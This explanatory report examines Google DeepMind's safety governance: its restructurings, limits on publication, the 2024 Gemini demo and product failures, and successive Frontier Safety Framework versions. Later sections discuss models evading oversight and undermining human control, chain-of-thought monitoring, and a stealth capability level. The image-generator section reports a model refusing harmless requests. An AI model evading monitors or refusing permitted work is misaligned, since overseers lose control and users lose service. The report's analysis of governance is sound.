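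In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app, the chatbot formerly called Bard, also moved to Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind* describes the aim as faster innovation. Hassabis now ran the teams that trained Google's main models, the researchers who studied the models' risks, and the team that offered the models to the public. A warning could reach him through fewer people, but he was also responsible for releasing the product.

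Google brought the two sides closer together in June 2025, when it named Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect. According to a memo seen by Semafor and quoted in *Google has appointed a chief AI architect*, his task was to join models to products with "faster iteration, and greater efficiency".

### Who could stop a launch?

By early 2025 Google described a firmer system than the one before ChatGPT, when most product teams could choose whether to ask for a review. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) sets out requirements for models and applications. Developers of a model must filter its training data and document how they trained it. A product that generates pictures or sound must include a reliable way to mark its output as artificial, such as Google's SynthID watermark, and a product for minors may need parental controls.

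After the tests, "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" examine the results, the safeguards and the remaining risks "before making a launch decision". These executives can therefore stop a release. They also oversee the policies they apply, so they can revise the rules they judge models against. A specialist who thinks a model is too dangerous has to persuade them, much as Gennai's reviewers had to persuade the leaders who approved Bard.

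Google DeepMind also has two councils of its own, described on its website. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which judges research, projects and partnerships against the AI Principles. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for dangerous models, such councils help approve the response when a test triggers a warning.

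Approving a response is a real power but not an independent veto, because the chairs are senior managers of the laboratory whose models they assess. Critics outside Google object that no body independent of the business can halt a launch. Google's internal panels have refused lucrative work, as its Cloud committee did with credit scoring in 2020, but that committee was turning down one customer. Executives would need much more courage to stop a new Gemini model, since doing so would hold up Search, the Gemini app and Google Cloud at once.

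### The limits on publication

Safety researchers who cannot stop a product can still publish what is wrong with it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made this harder. The company placed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic and required authors to convince more colleagues before publishing. Researchers also said it had become reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make Gemini look bad compared with rival models.

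Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said it published them after the developer of the affected system had a chance to fix the problem.

Only part of this matters for safety. If Google keeps a more efficient training method to itself for six months, the public loses little protection, and some people who worry about the AI race would welcome the delay. Suppressing an unflattering comparison is worse, because outsiders cannot run most of Google's internal tests and depend on its researchers to publish the results. But the habit predated the merger, going back at least to Google's review of sensitive research in 2020.

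Google was already publishing research on safety before the limits. By February 2025 it had counted more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety from across the company. Its selection of recent titles, dated June 2024 to January 2025, includes a study of whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones and a set of tools, called Gemma Scope, for examining how Google's open models work internally. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* suggests that the company was not hiding the subject. The category is broad, though, since the selection also includes the technical paper for Imagen 3, an image generator. All of these papers came out before the Financial Times article, so they cannot show what the new rules held back.

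### Closer to the product, or under its deadlines?

Defenders of the merger can say that it put safety researchers where they could change the models. The best evidence is how Google DeepMind organized its technical safety work, which Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan summarized in August 2024 in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. Their team, which works on preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI, had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. These percentages do not show how large the team was or whether it kept pace with the teams building Gemini. Dragan's wider organization also included the group that trained current Gemini models to behave safely, so the people working on future and current risks had the same boss.

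The merger spread pressure for speed to DeepMind, which supports the opposing view that it gave a cautious research laboratory a product schedule. Hassabis asked for speed in his own note, and every later reorganization had speed among its aims. But the merger did not create that pressure. Google had already rushed Bard out while DeepMind was still a separate laboratory. It is also hard to say how cautious DeepMind would have remained on its own, with OpenAI setting the pace for everyone.

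A leadership change in 2026 gave the critics another argument. On August 5 Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind and became its chair. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, reporting directly to Pichai, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis's message to staff. In his own message, Kavukcuoglu said the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, but he also called for "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

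The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was by then concentrating its AI leadership in California. insider.gr's *Google*, relaying the Financial Times, said the aim was to turn London's culture of scientific research into a business built on AI products. That is close to what DeepMind's founders had hoped to avoid when they asked for independence.

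Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late that summer, but the delay is not clear evidence that Google was putting caution ahead of speed. Company sources told Axios that it was partly due to low morale, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) also described burnout, which deadlines can cause even when a laboratory misses them.

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 people working on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind into global affairs. The group tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers and studied the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the move in early September. Some of the team feared they would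 no longer know what Gemini's developers were doing or which questions to ask. Several asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but Google refused.

Those fears support the merger's defenders better than anything in Google's announcements does. People who had good reason to complain about Google DeepMind wanted to stay in it, because being near the developers helped them find risks. But the move also shows that their place there had little protection. In 2024 Pichai had argued that responsibility teams should sit close to the models. In 2026 Google told the Wall Street Journal that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on safety. Either argument is reasonable alone, but under the second, Google moved the work back to the division that had housed Gennai's reviewers when they objected to Bard.

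Google denied that the change would weaken its safety programs, and many of its other teams work on safety, including researchers who stayed in Google DeepMind. The effect depends largely on whether the team that moved keeps its access to new models. A tester inside Google DeepMind could learn about a new model by working alongside the people training it, but a tester in global affairs may have to find out that the model exists before asking to see it.

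## Were the edited Gemini demo and the product failures of 2024 lapses in safety?

Google announced the merged laboratory's first major model, Gemini, on December 6, 2023. Over the next six months, Google embarrassed itself publicly three times. It promoted Gemini with a heavily edited video, switched off an image generator that had drawn racially diverse Nazis, and gave search users a summary that suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza. Commentators often attribute Google's mistakes in this period to a rush to catch up. *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026), a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, mentions Google's "early stumbles" and "a desperate move to play catch up".

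These were different kinds of failure. Google's video was misleading marketing because it exaggerated what the product could do. The image generator's failure was a lapse in safety work, because Google had built a safeguard and tested it badly. The search summaries, called AI Overviews, were mainly unreliable, though some of their answers were unsafe to follow. Skipping safety tests altogether would have been a worse fault, but there is no good evidence that Google did so in any of the three cases.

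### The "Hands-on with Gemini" video

In the video, a person draws, gestures and handles objects on a table while chatting with Gemini, which replies aloud almost at once. Gemini was working from still images and typed text, but a viewer would assume that it could see live video, hear speech and answer at the speed of conversation.

Google filmed a pair of hands doing the activities. Its staff then gave Gemini still frames from the footage one by one, with typed questions, and Gemini answered in writing. They picked the best exchanges and edited them together, according to Assembly, a trade magazine relaying a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson. They also shortened the answers, cut the waiting time and added the voices, taking the person's lines from the typed prompts.

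Those prompts gave Gemini more help than the video suggests. In one scene, a person squeezes a rubber duck and remarks on the squeak, and Gemini then works out what the duck is made of. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Gemini had received a still picture of the duck and a typed explanation that it squeaked when squeezed.

In another scene, Gemini follows a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. According to *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's blog for developers, staff numbered the cups' positions, told Gemini where the ball started and worked through two swaps with the correct answers before asking about a third. Chen, a creative director at Google, admitted that Gemini sometimes got the game wrong, especially when someone swapped two empty cups. His post also shows that Gemini mistook a picture of a fist for a person knocking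 on a wooden door. It recognized rock, paper, scissors after staff showed it all three hand shapes together and hinted that this was a game.

The most misleading scene involves a world map. The person asks Gemini for a game idea, and Gemini seems to invent one in which it gives clues and the player points to a country. According to Chen's post, staff had typed in the rules and a sample round with a wrong guess and a right one. So Gemini did not invent the game, though it did produce the clues and judge the guesses.

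Google did disclose some of this. Kelley Drye, a law firm that reviewed the case, notes that the video opens with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". The description underneath added that Google had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers, but viewers had to click "more" to read it. Neither notice mentioned the still pictures or the typing. To learn about those, viewers had to follow a link to Chen's post, which Google published on the same day as the video. Anyone who looked could therefore find out how Google made the video, but most people do not read a developer blog after watching an advertisement.

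When critics objected, Google replied that the prompts and outputs were real. Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* that Hsiao, who ran Bard, called the video "completely real" apart from the shortening. This was a poor answer, because the critics objected mainly to the speech, the live video and the speed. The answer also fits the map scene badly, since the request in the video differs from the prompt in Chen's post.

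Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leaders, gave a better defense. He said the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like", and he posted a second demonstration of the model at work. In it, Gemini took a still picture and some typed text and replied in four or five seconds, according to Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023). So the underlying ability existed. But on launch day, a social media post promoting the video said the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action", as Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* shows. The post presented the video as showing what the model could do now, rather than what a future product might do.

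Some Google employees were unhappy with the video. One said that it gave an unrealistic picture of how easy it was to get impressive results, and others shared jokes about it, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023), which relays reports by Bloomberg and The Information. Chen's hints and worked examples confirm that the results were harder to get than the video suggested.

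The Decoder found a similar problem in Google's test scores. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, Google compared Gemini Ultra's score under an elaborate prompting method with GPT-4's score under a simpler one. When both models used the simpler method, Gemini Ultra did 2.7 percent worse than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The public also could not try Gemini Ultra, the version in the video, until the following year. Bard used the weaker Gemini Pro, which Robison described as roughly comparable to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

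Google changed very little until the National Advertising Division, the industry's watchdog for American advertising, asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast. In September 2024, nine months after the video came out, Google agreed to unlist it, so that it would no longer appear in search results, and to show it only alongside the post explaining how it was made. The watchdog did not rule on whether the claims were misleading, according to its announcement, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (BBB National Programs, 2024).

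Calling the edited demo a lapse in safety would be a stretch. It made Gemini look more capable than it was, and a company concealing a danger would want the opposite. But the editing does affect how far to trust Google's statements about its own models, and outsiders would soon depend on those statements for the results of its tests for severe dangers.

### The image generator

In early February 2024 Google let its Gemini chatbot, formerly Bard, create pictures of people. Within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, female popes and Vikings of color. The chatbot sometimes refused to depict white people at all. Conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people, and on February 22 Google stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people.

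The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, named two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). The first was in the tuning, the extra training that adjusts a finished model's behavior. Google wanted requests for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to produce people of various ethnicities, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a picture of a particular historical group. The second was that the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

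Google had a good reason for the tuning. It had withheld the first Imagen over biased pictures of people, and the new feature ran on Imagen 2. The tuning was a safeguard against that bias, an everyday harm. It worked on the requests Google had in mind but did damage on other requests.

SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that Google approved the feature only after several internal reviews, but did not test "all the ways that the feature might deliver unexpected results". No company could test all of them, so that alone is a weak criticism. But popes and Vikings are well-known subjects, and a tester checking whether the tuning kept historical images accurate could have found the problem in a few minutes.

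The refusals are harder to judge because Raghavan wrote that the model became too cautious "over time" without saying whether this happened before or after the launch. Tests should have found the problem if it arose before the launch, but catching a later change would have required Google to keep monitoring the product once it was public.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was blunter than Raghavan. "We definitely messed up on the image generation," he told an audience in San Francisco, blaming mostly "not thorough testing". This is the best evidence that the safeguard was badly tested, because Brin was working on Google's AI at the time and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the company's faults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*, also reports his claim that the results were already at least 80 percent better on "the test cases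 that we've covered". But the failures had come from cases Google had not covered, so that figure is less reassuring than it sounds.

The chatbot's written answers also caused trouble, including one that equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. The two faults Raghavan identified concern pictures and do not explain that answer. Brin said that Google still did not know why its model leaned left in many cases, and that anyone who tested rival models deeply enough would find equally strange answers.

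Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff on February 27. He listed remedies that included structural changes, "improved launch processes" and more red-teaming (quoted in Albergotti, 2024; Michigan Public, 2024). He didn't specify in the list what would change, but Google followed up on the launch processes and red-teaming in its reorganization that April.

The episode also weakens an anonymous former Google employee's claim to Fox Business that the company had stopped caring about fairness, since Google had tuned its image generator to show a range of people. The former employee also said, more plausibly, that the generative AI teams did not have to work with the fairness specialists because the two groups had different bosses. That could explain why a well-meant safeguard was crude, although the former employee did not say who had worked on it.

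### AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google places in its search results. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Google first offered them in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment under another name. A year later it switched them on for everyone in the United States. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that the summaries would reach hundreds of millions of people within a week and more than a billion by the end of the year.

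Within days, users were sharing absurd answers. One suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another gave a serious answer to the question of how many rocks a person should eat. Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, responded on May 30 in Google's *AI Overviews*. She wrote that the company had tested the feature extensively before launch, with red-teaming, samples of typical searches and trials on a share of real search traffic. She added that the system was built to show only information backed up by top web results, so it rarely made things up the way a chatbot does.

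By her account, most of the errors came from the sources. Hardly anyone had asked Google about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and few web pages discussed it seriously. One of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The system found that page and summarized it faithfully. The glue suggestion came from a joke on a discussion forum. In a small number of cases, the system misread the language of a page.

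This explanation is convincing as far as it goes, but it also shows a flaw in the design. In ordinary search results, a reader can often tell from the title or the website that a page is a joke. A summary removes most of those clues and presents the joke as Google's own answer. Google's rule that an answer must have support on the web did not stop the rocks answer, which had such support.

Google's tests were also poorly suited to finding the problem. Samples of typical searches show how a system handles common questions, but Reid acknowledged that the errors generally came from uncommon ones. People in the field already knew that some searches have few good sources, and called this a "data void". Google could have tested more of these searches before the launch, though many of the strange searches were new and some people seem to have been trying to produce errors.

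Reid said that Google had since made more than a dozen technical changes. The system became better at recognizing nonsensical questions, drew less on satire and humor, and relied less on forum posts where they might give misleading advice. Google also restricted the summaries for some kinds of searches and tightened its controls on health questions. These changes match the causes she described. Google kept the feature, and the trade site Search Engine Roundtable took her message to be that AI Overviews were here to stay.

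Reid wrote that Google had found a content policy violation in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure covers answers that were harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's policies, but an answer can be wrong without violating them. Even at that rate, a billion different queries could yield about 140 violations. Reid gave no figure for accuracy, saying only that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts Google already showed above its search results.

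Reid also said that many of the worst screenshots were fakes, including some that appeared to give dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant, depression and leaving dogs in cars. She may well be right, but only Google has the records. She encouraged readers to run the searches themselves, but Google had already changed the system, so the results could show little about what it had produced before.

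Raghavan's February apology makes the launch of AI Overviews look worse, because in it he warned that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and other sensitive topics and recommended Google Search instead. Three months later Google put generated answers into Search itself, where people had good reason to trust them. A silly picture of a Viking does little harm, but bad advice about food or health can injure someone who follows it. AI Overviews therefore raised a more serious safety question than the image generator did, even though Google appears to have tested them more carefully.

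### Was haste the cause?

Google was in a hurry in these years, as the code red and the hundred-day deadline for Bard show, but hurry did not necessarily cause each later mistake.

There is little evidence that Google rushed the video. Filming, choosing, editing and explaining it all took effort, and a rushed team could have made a plainer film more quickly. Google more likely wanted to look better than OpenAI. The Decoder drew that conclusion from the video and the MMLU comparison together, and Google had also learned from the error in Bard's first advertisement how much damage an unflattering example could do. Competition may explain why Google showed off Gemini Ultra before the public could use it, but competitive pressure can tempt a company to exaggerate even when it has plenty of time.

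The evidence that Google rushed is stronger for the image generator. Brin admitted that the testing was not thorough, but did not blame a deadline. Albergotti inferred that the debacle "shows how fast Google is moving", though he also thought that every company building such products faced the same technical problem. AP noted that competitive pressure to release image generators had grown since Google withheld Imagen in 2022. The former employee who told Fox Business about "shortcuts" was talking mostly about Bard, but also said that Google promoted people for launching products rather than improving existing ones, which would encourage thin testing even without competition. Google had broken up its Responsible Innovation team weeks before the launch, but nobody has shown that this affected the reviews.

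AI Overviews fit the claim least well, because Google had tested them on volunteers for a year. 9to5Google (2024) noticed that the summaries appeared less often at launch than during the trial, which suggests that Google had become more selective about when to show them. If Google rushed anything, it was the expansion from volunteers to hundreds of millions of people in about a week. A slower expansion would have exposed fewer users to the same errors. Google does sometimes work that way. In August 2026 it tested AI-generated pictures in AI Overviews on a small scale and soon decided to stop, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026) reported.

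Better evidence of a safety lapse would be a launch schedule that cut a test short, or a reviewer who was refused more time. Reporters found similar evidence about Bard, which two reviewers had recommended holding back. No comparable witness has spoken publicly about the image generator or AI Overviews.

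## What rules did Google write for dangerous models?

In May 2024 Google published the Frontier Safety Framework, its first rules for severe dangers from its most capable models. Google was the third of the leading AI companies to adopt such rules, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI. Twelve companies had published them by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

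Google wrote its own rules for dangerous models, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and can change them when it likes. It published version 1.0 on May 17, 2024, version 2.0 on February 4, 2025, version 3.0 on September 22, 2025 and version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest five months later (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

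### From a hacker's plan to a launch decision

Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google starts from a threat model, an account of how a particular kind of attacker could use an AI model to do severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company builds one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google drew on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and the judgement of its own staff, and it called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain.

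Google derives a critical capability level from the threat model. This level is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm. A model reaches the cyber level when it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the help an attacker gets beyond what is possible without generative AI. Google does not define "severe" in the framework, so outsiders cannot tell exactly where the level lies.

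Google uses early warning evaluations to measure how close a model is to the critical level of the abilities in the threat model. A tester might ask the model to find a flaw in a practice network and break in through it. Google gives the model suitable tools and computing time, because an attacker would do the same. It sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level to leave time to prepare. Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

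An alert does not by itself stop a launch, but Google has to assess how near the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable because an alert that comes too early is of little use, but it also lets Google respond to a warning by making the next one less likely. The framework does not require Google to announce the change.

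Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google DeepMind (2025) explained in an April post that anyone who obtains them can bypass the safety guardrails. For the cyber level, Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+. This is the second level of a scale devised by the research organization RAND, plus measures such as background checks, simulated break-ins and a round-the-clock response team to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state.

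Google concedes that well-resourced states might want such a model too. It argues that stronger security would probably slow innovation too much to be worthwhile, because defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt after a theft. Google may be right, but only if defenders keep pace with whoever holds the stolen model, and the framework gives no evidence that they would.

Other safeguards limit what users can get out of the model. Google can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, suspend accounts or verify users' identities. Google then tests whether attackers can get around these measures. For a model at a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level.

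Finally, Google may release the model outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The people who decide can consider how well the safeguards work, how many users will have access and how often anyone has attempted this kind of misuse. They can also consider what rivals have already released, because Google's release adds little danger if another company's public model is as useful to hackers and has weaker safeguards.

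This reasoning is sound for a single release, since a hacker would use the other model instead. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. The clause also gives the most freedom to a company that is behind, because it has more rival models to cite.

### Four versions in 23 months

Google changed almost every part of this procedure between 2024 and 2026.

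| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Autonomous models, biological attacks, cyberattacks, automated AI research | CBRN attacks, cyberattacks, automated AI research; deceptive models (exploratory) | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, automated AI research; misalignment (illustrative only) | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment together |
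| When tests are due | Aim: every sixfold rise in "effective compute" and every three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly", and after an exceptional jump in ability | For a new model's first release outside Google; again if a later version is materially stronger | Before the first outside release; again if a later version's gains could undermine the case for accepting its risks |
| Internal use | Monitoring, among the stricter optional safeguards | No approval needed | Approval for large-scale use of a model at a critical level for AI research | Approval for high-risk use of a model at a critical level for AI research or the tracked level for stealth |
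| Security for the cyber level | None assigned | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Who approves a launch | Not stated | A "corporate governance body", for general availability only | A "governance function", for any outside release | A "governance function", for any outside release |
| If safeguards are not ready | A hold, or additional protocols | Response plan "may involve" a hold | No mention of a hold; no outside release without approval | No mention of a hold; no outside release without approval |

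Version 1.0 had the most precise testing schedule. Google planned to design its tests so that a model would trigger them before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. Effective compute is a single measure of the computing power, data and better methods that have gone into a model, and a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly two to two and a half times larger.

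In version 2.0, Google replaced this schedule with an intention to test its strongest models "regularly", which is so vague that it would be hard to violate. Version 3.0 tied the full assessment to a model's release, and in version 3.1 Google specified that the assessment comes before the release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. This rule protects the public better than the intention to test "regularly" did. A model that stays inside Google could still go longer without a full assessment than under the original schedule, although Google now runs lighter checks when it finishes a round of training.

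Google also changed its critical levels for cyberattacks. Version 1.0 had one for models that could fully automate attacks on poorly defended organizations and another for models that would let an amateur carry out severe attacks, such as those on national infrastructure. In version 2.0, a model would reach the severe-attack level if it cut the cost of such attacks by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. Version 3.0 has a single cyber level, with no numerical threshold and no separate mention of poorly defended organizations.

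*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, said that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. Concentrating on severe harm is defensible, but outsiders have less to check without the number. Version 3.0 also dropped the number from the level for AI research. Version 2.0 gave a doubling in the speed of progress as its example, while version 3.0 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating".

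Google's rules also became less clear about who decides. In version 2.0, Google named three councils that might approve a response plan, including the two at Google DeepMind, but it dropped the names in version 3.0. Version 3.1 added a one-paragraph section on governance, which the GovAI commentary criticizes for not identifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

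On the day version 2.0 came out, Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, told Semafor that because the company led on capabilities, "we have to be at the forefront on the responsibility safety side" (*Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025). Google was less firm in the document itself, where it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that condition in version 3.0, which was an improvement, but that version was also the first to list rivals' weaker safeguards among the things Google may weigh before a release.

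### Putting a model "on hold"

In version 1.0, Google wrote that if a dangerous model was ready before its safeguards were, "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Either step was meant to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, and that Google did not deploy such a model without appropriate safeguards.

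Although Google never promised unconditionally to pause, it left itself less choice than it seems. A more precise test may show that a model is further from the critical level than Google feared, but it cannot make up for missing security. If the model really was about to reach that level, it is hard to see how anything except a halt would have served the stated purpose.

Critics were unimpressed at the time. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a forum post from May 2024, complained that the framework "doesn't contain commitments", and another post was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* argued more favorably that any framework was far better than none and that this one at least applied to all of Google.

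Version 2.0 made the hold optional. Google wrote that its response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until it could apply adequate safeguards. It no longer committed to preventing models from reaching a critical level without appropriate security. It also required an approved safety case only before general availability, which it defined as a public release for production use without significant restrictions. Under that wording, Google could have released a dangerous model to the public as an experiment without an approved safety case.

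Google dropped the hold in version 3.0 and has not restored it. But the same version extended the approval requirement to every release outside the company, so under the rules a model still cannot launch until its safeguards are ready.

Google wrote no such replacement for its promise about development. Version 3.0 sets conditions under which a model at a critical level is acceptable for "further development", and security is one of them. Google can meet the security condition by reaching the recommended level, or by judging its security adequate on other grounds, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google does not state anywhere that it would stop training a model that failed the condition. In version 3.1, Google tightened the passage slightly by deleting "for example", which had made the conditions look like illustrations.

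Google therefore did weaken its pledge about development. On releases, it lowered its standard in February 2025 and largely restored it that September, though it can now count other companies' weak safeguards in its own favor. In Google's defense, the original wording had little time to take effect, because Google aimed to have the framework working by early 2025 and replaced the sentence on February 4. However, Google DeepMind (2025), announcing version 2.0, wrote that it had already used the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0.

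Google did not explain the deletion at the time. Flynn and colleagues did not mention it in their announcement, and it does not appear in the change log of version 3.1. Google may have thought that the approval step made a separate promise unnecessary, which would be a good reason in the case of launches.

The missing words would also matter less if Google waited anyway. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, it gave trusted cyber defenders access first and withheld the model from ordinary customers while strengthening safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). This was in effect a hold on general release, though Google planned to give those defenders a version without cyber guardrails. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the three major laboratories'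 practical decisions had seemed reasonable so far, but that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

### Manipulation, misalignment and tracked levels

Version 1.0 dealt only with people misusing a model and left for later the danger of misalignment, in which a model itself acts against its operators' intentions. Version 2.0 set two exploratory levels for misalignment. A model would reach the lower one if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google's remedy was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model would reach the higher level once this monitoring was no longer enough. Google had no remedy for that level and said it was researching one.

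In version 3.0, Google called these levels "illustrative only" and attached no conditions to them. It did more about misalignment elsewhere, by requiring safety cases for the large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Flynn and colleagues said this was because such a model might act without direction and developers would probably build it into their own AI work.

The other addition in version 3.0 was harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of conversations with people, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google labels the level exploratory because the research is at an early stage. It does not ask for very demanding security measures, reasoning that the harm would come more slowly than with other dangers and that society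 could defend itself.

Version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. A model at a tracked level is a concern in its own right, whereas an alert threshold warns that a model is approaching a critical level.

One of the two thresholds Google defined covers models that give attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack with significant consequences. When a model reaches this threshold, Google has to develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and approve that risk before releasing the model outside the company. It does not have to write a safety case or meet a particular level of security.

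The other tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness, is defined in almost the same words as the lower misalignment level. A model that reaches this level triggers periodic assessments of the risk that it will undermine human control. These assessments must account for high-risk internal uses, such as building Google's own security systems. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

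Google moved this ability to a less serious category but attached real duties to it for the first time. It also removed the higher misalignment level, which covered models that monitoring cannot catch. This is worrying because a developer that relies on monitoring needs to know when monitoring stops working. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Google reported in October 2026 that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon without safeguards was approaching the tracked level for stealth.

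The GovAI commentary calls tracked levels good practice because they make Google act before a risk becomes severe. It also notes that Google never explains the difference between significant and severe CBRN harm, and that the definition of the stealth level doesn't make clear which tests would determine whether a model has reached it.

The framework has no tracked level for cyberattacks. A model that helped criminals break into many small businesses might do significant harm without reaching the critical level, and it would then trigger no safeguards under the framework unless it crossed the alert threshold. Google created this gap in version 3.0, when it dropped its level for attacks on poorly defended organizations. Google's ordinary safety policies still apply to such a model.

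### The AI Principles of 2025

Google rewrote its 2018 AI Principles on February 4, 2025, the same day it published version 2.0. The new text has three themes: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaboration. Google removed its list of things it would not build, which included weapons, and instead promised more generally to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

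James Manyika and Demis Hassabis gave Google's reasons in a post that day. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and supports national security. This is an understandable case for working with the armed forces of democracies, but it explains less well why Google also dropped its surveillance pledge, which had ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms.

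The Frontier Safety Framework's rules on weapons cover only outsiders who misuse a Google model, so the framework does not replace Google's old ban on weapons. For dangers outside the framework, version 3.1 refers to the AI Principles, but Google had already removed the ban from them.

### What Google has to publish

None of the four versions requires Google to publish a test result. In version 1.0, Google wrote only that it was exploring whether to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached a threshold in its tests. Since version 2.0, it has aimed to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A dangerous model with working safeguards would not meet that description. Google may also consider telling other organizations, but it sets no deadline for any of these disclosures.

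Google DeepMind's website refers readers to its safety reports for full evaluation results and to its model cards for summaries. This describes a practice but, again, sets no deadline for publishing a report after a release. Google's firmer promises to publish are outside the framework, in voluntary commitments it made to the White House, through the G7 and at the Seoul summit. Fortune (2025) reviewed these commitments.

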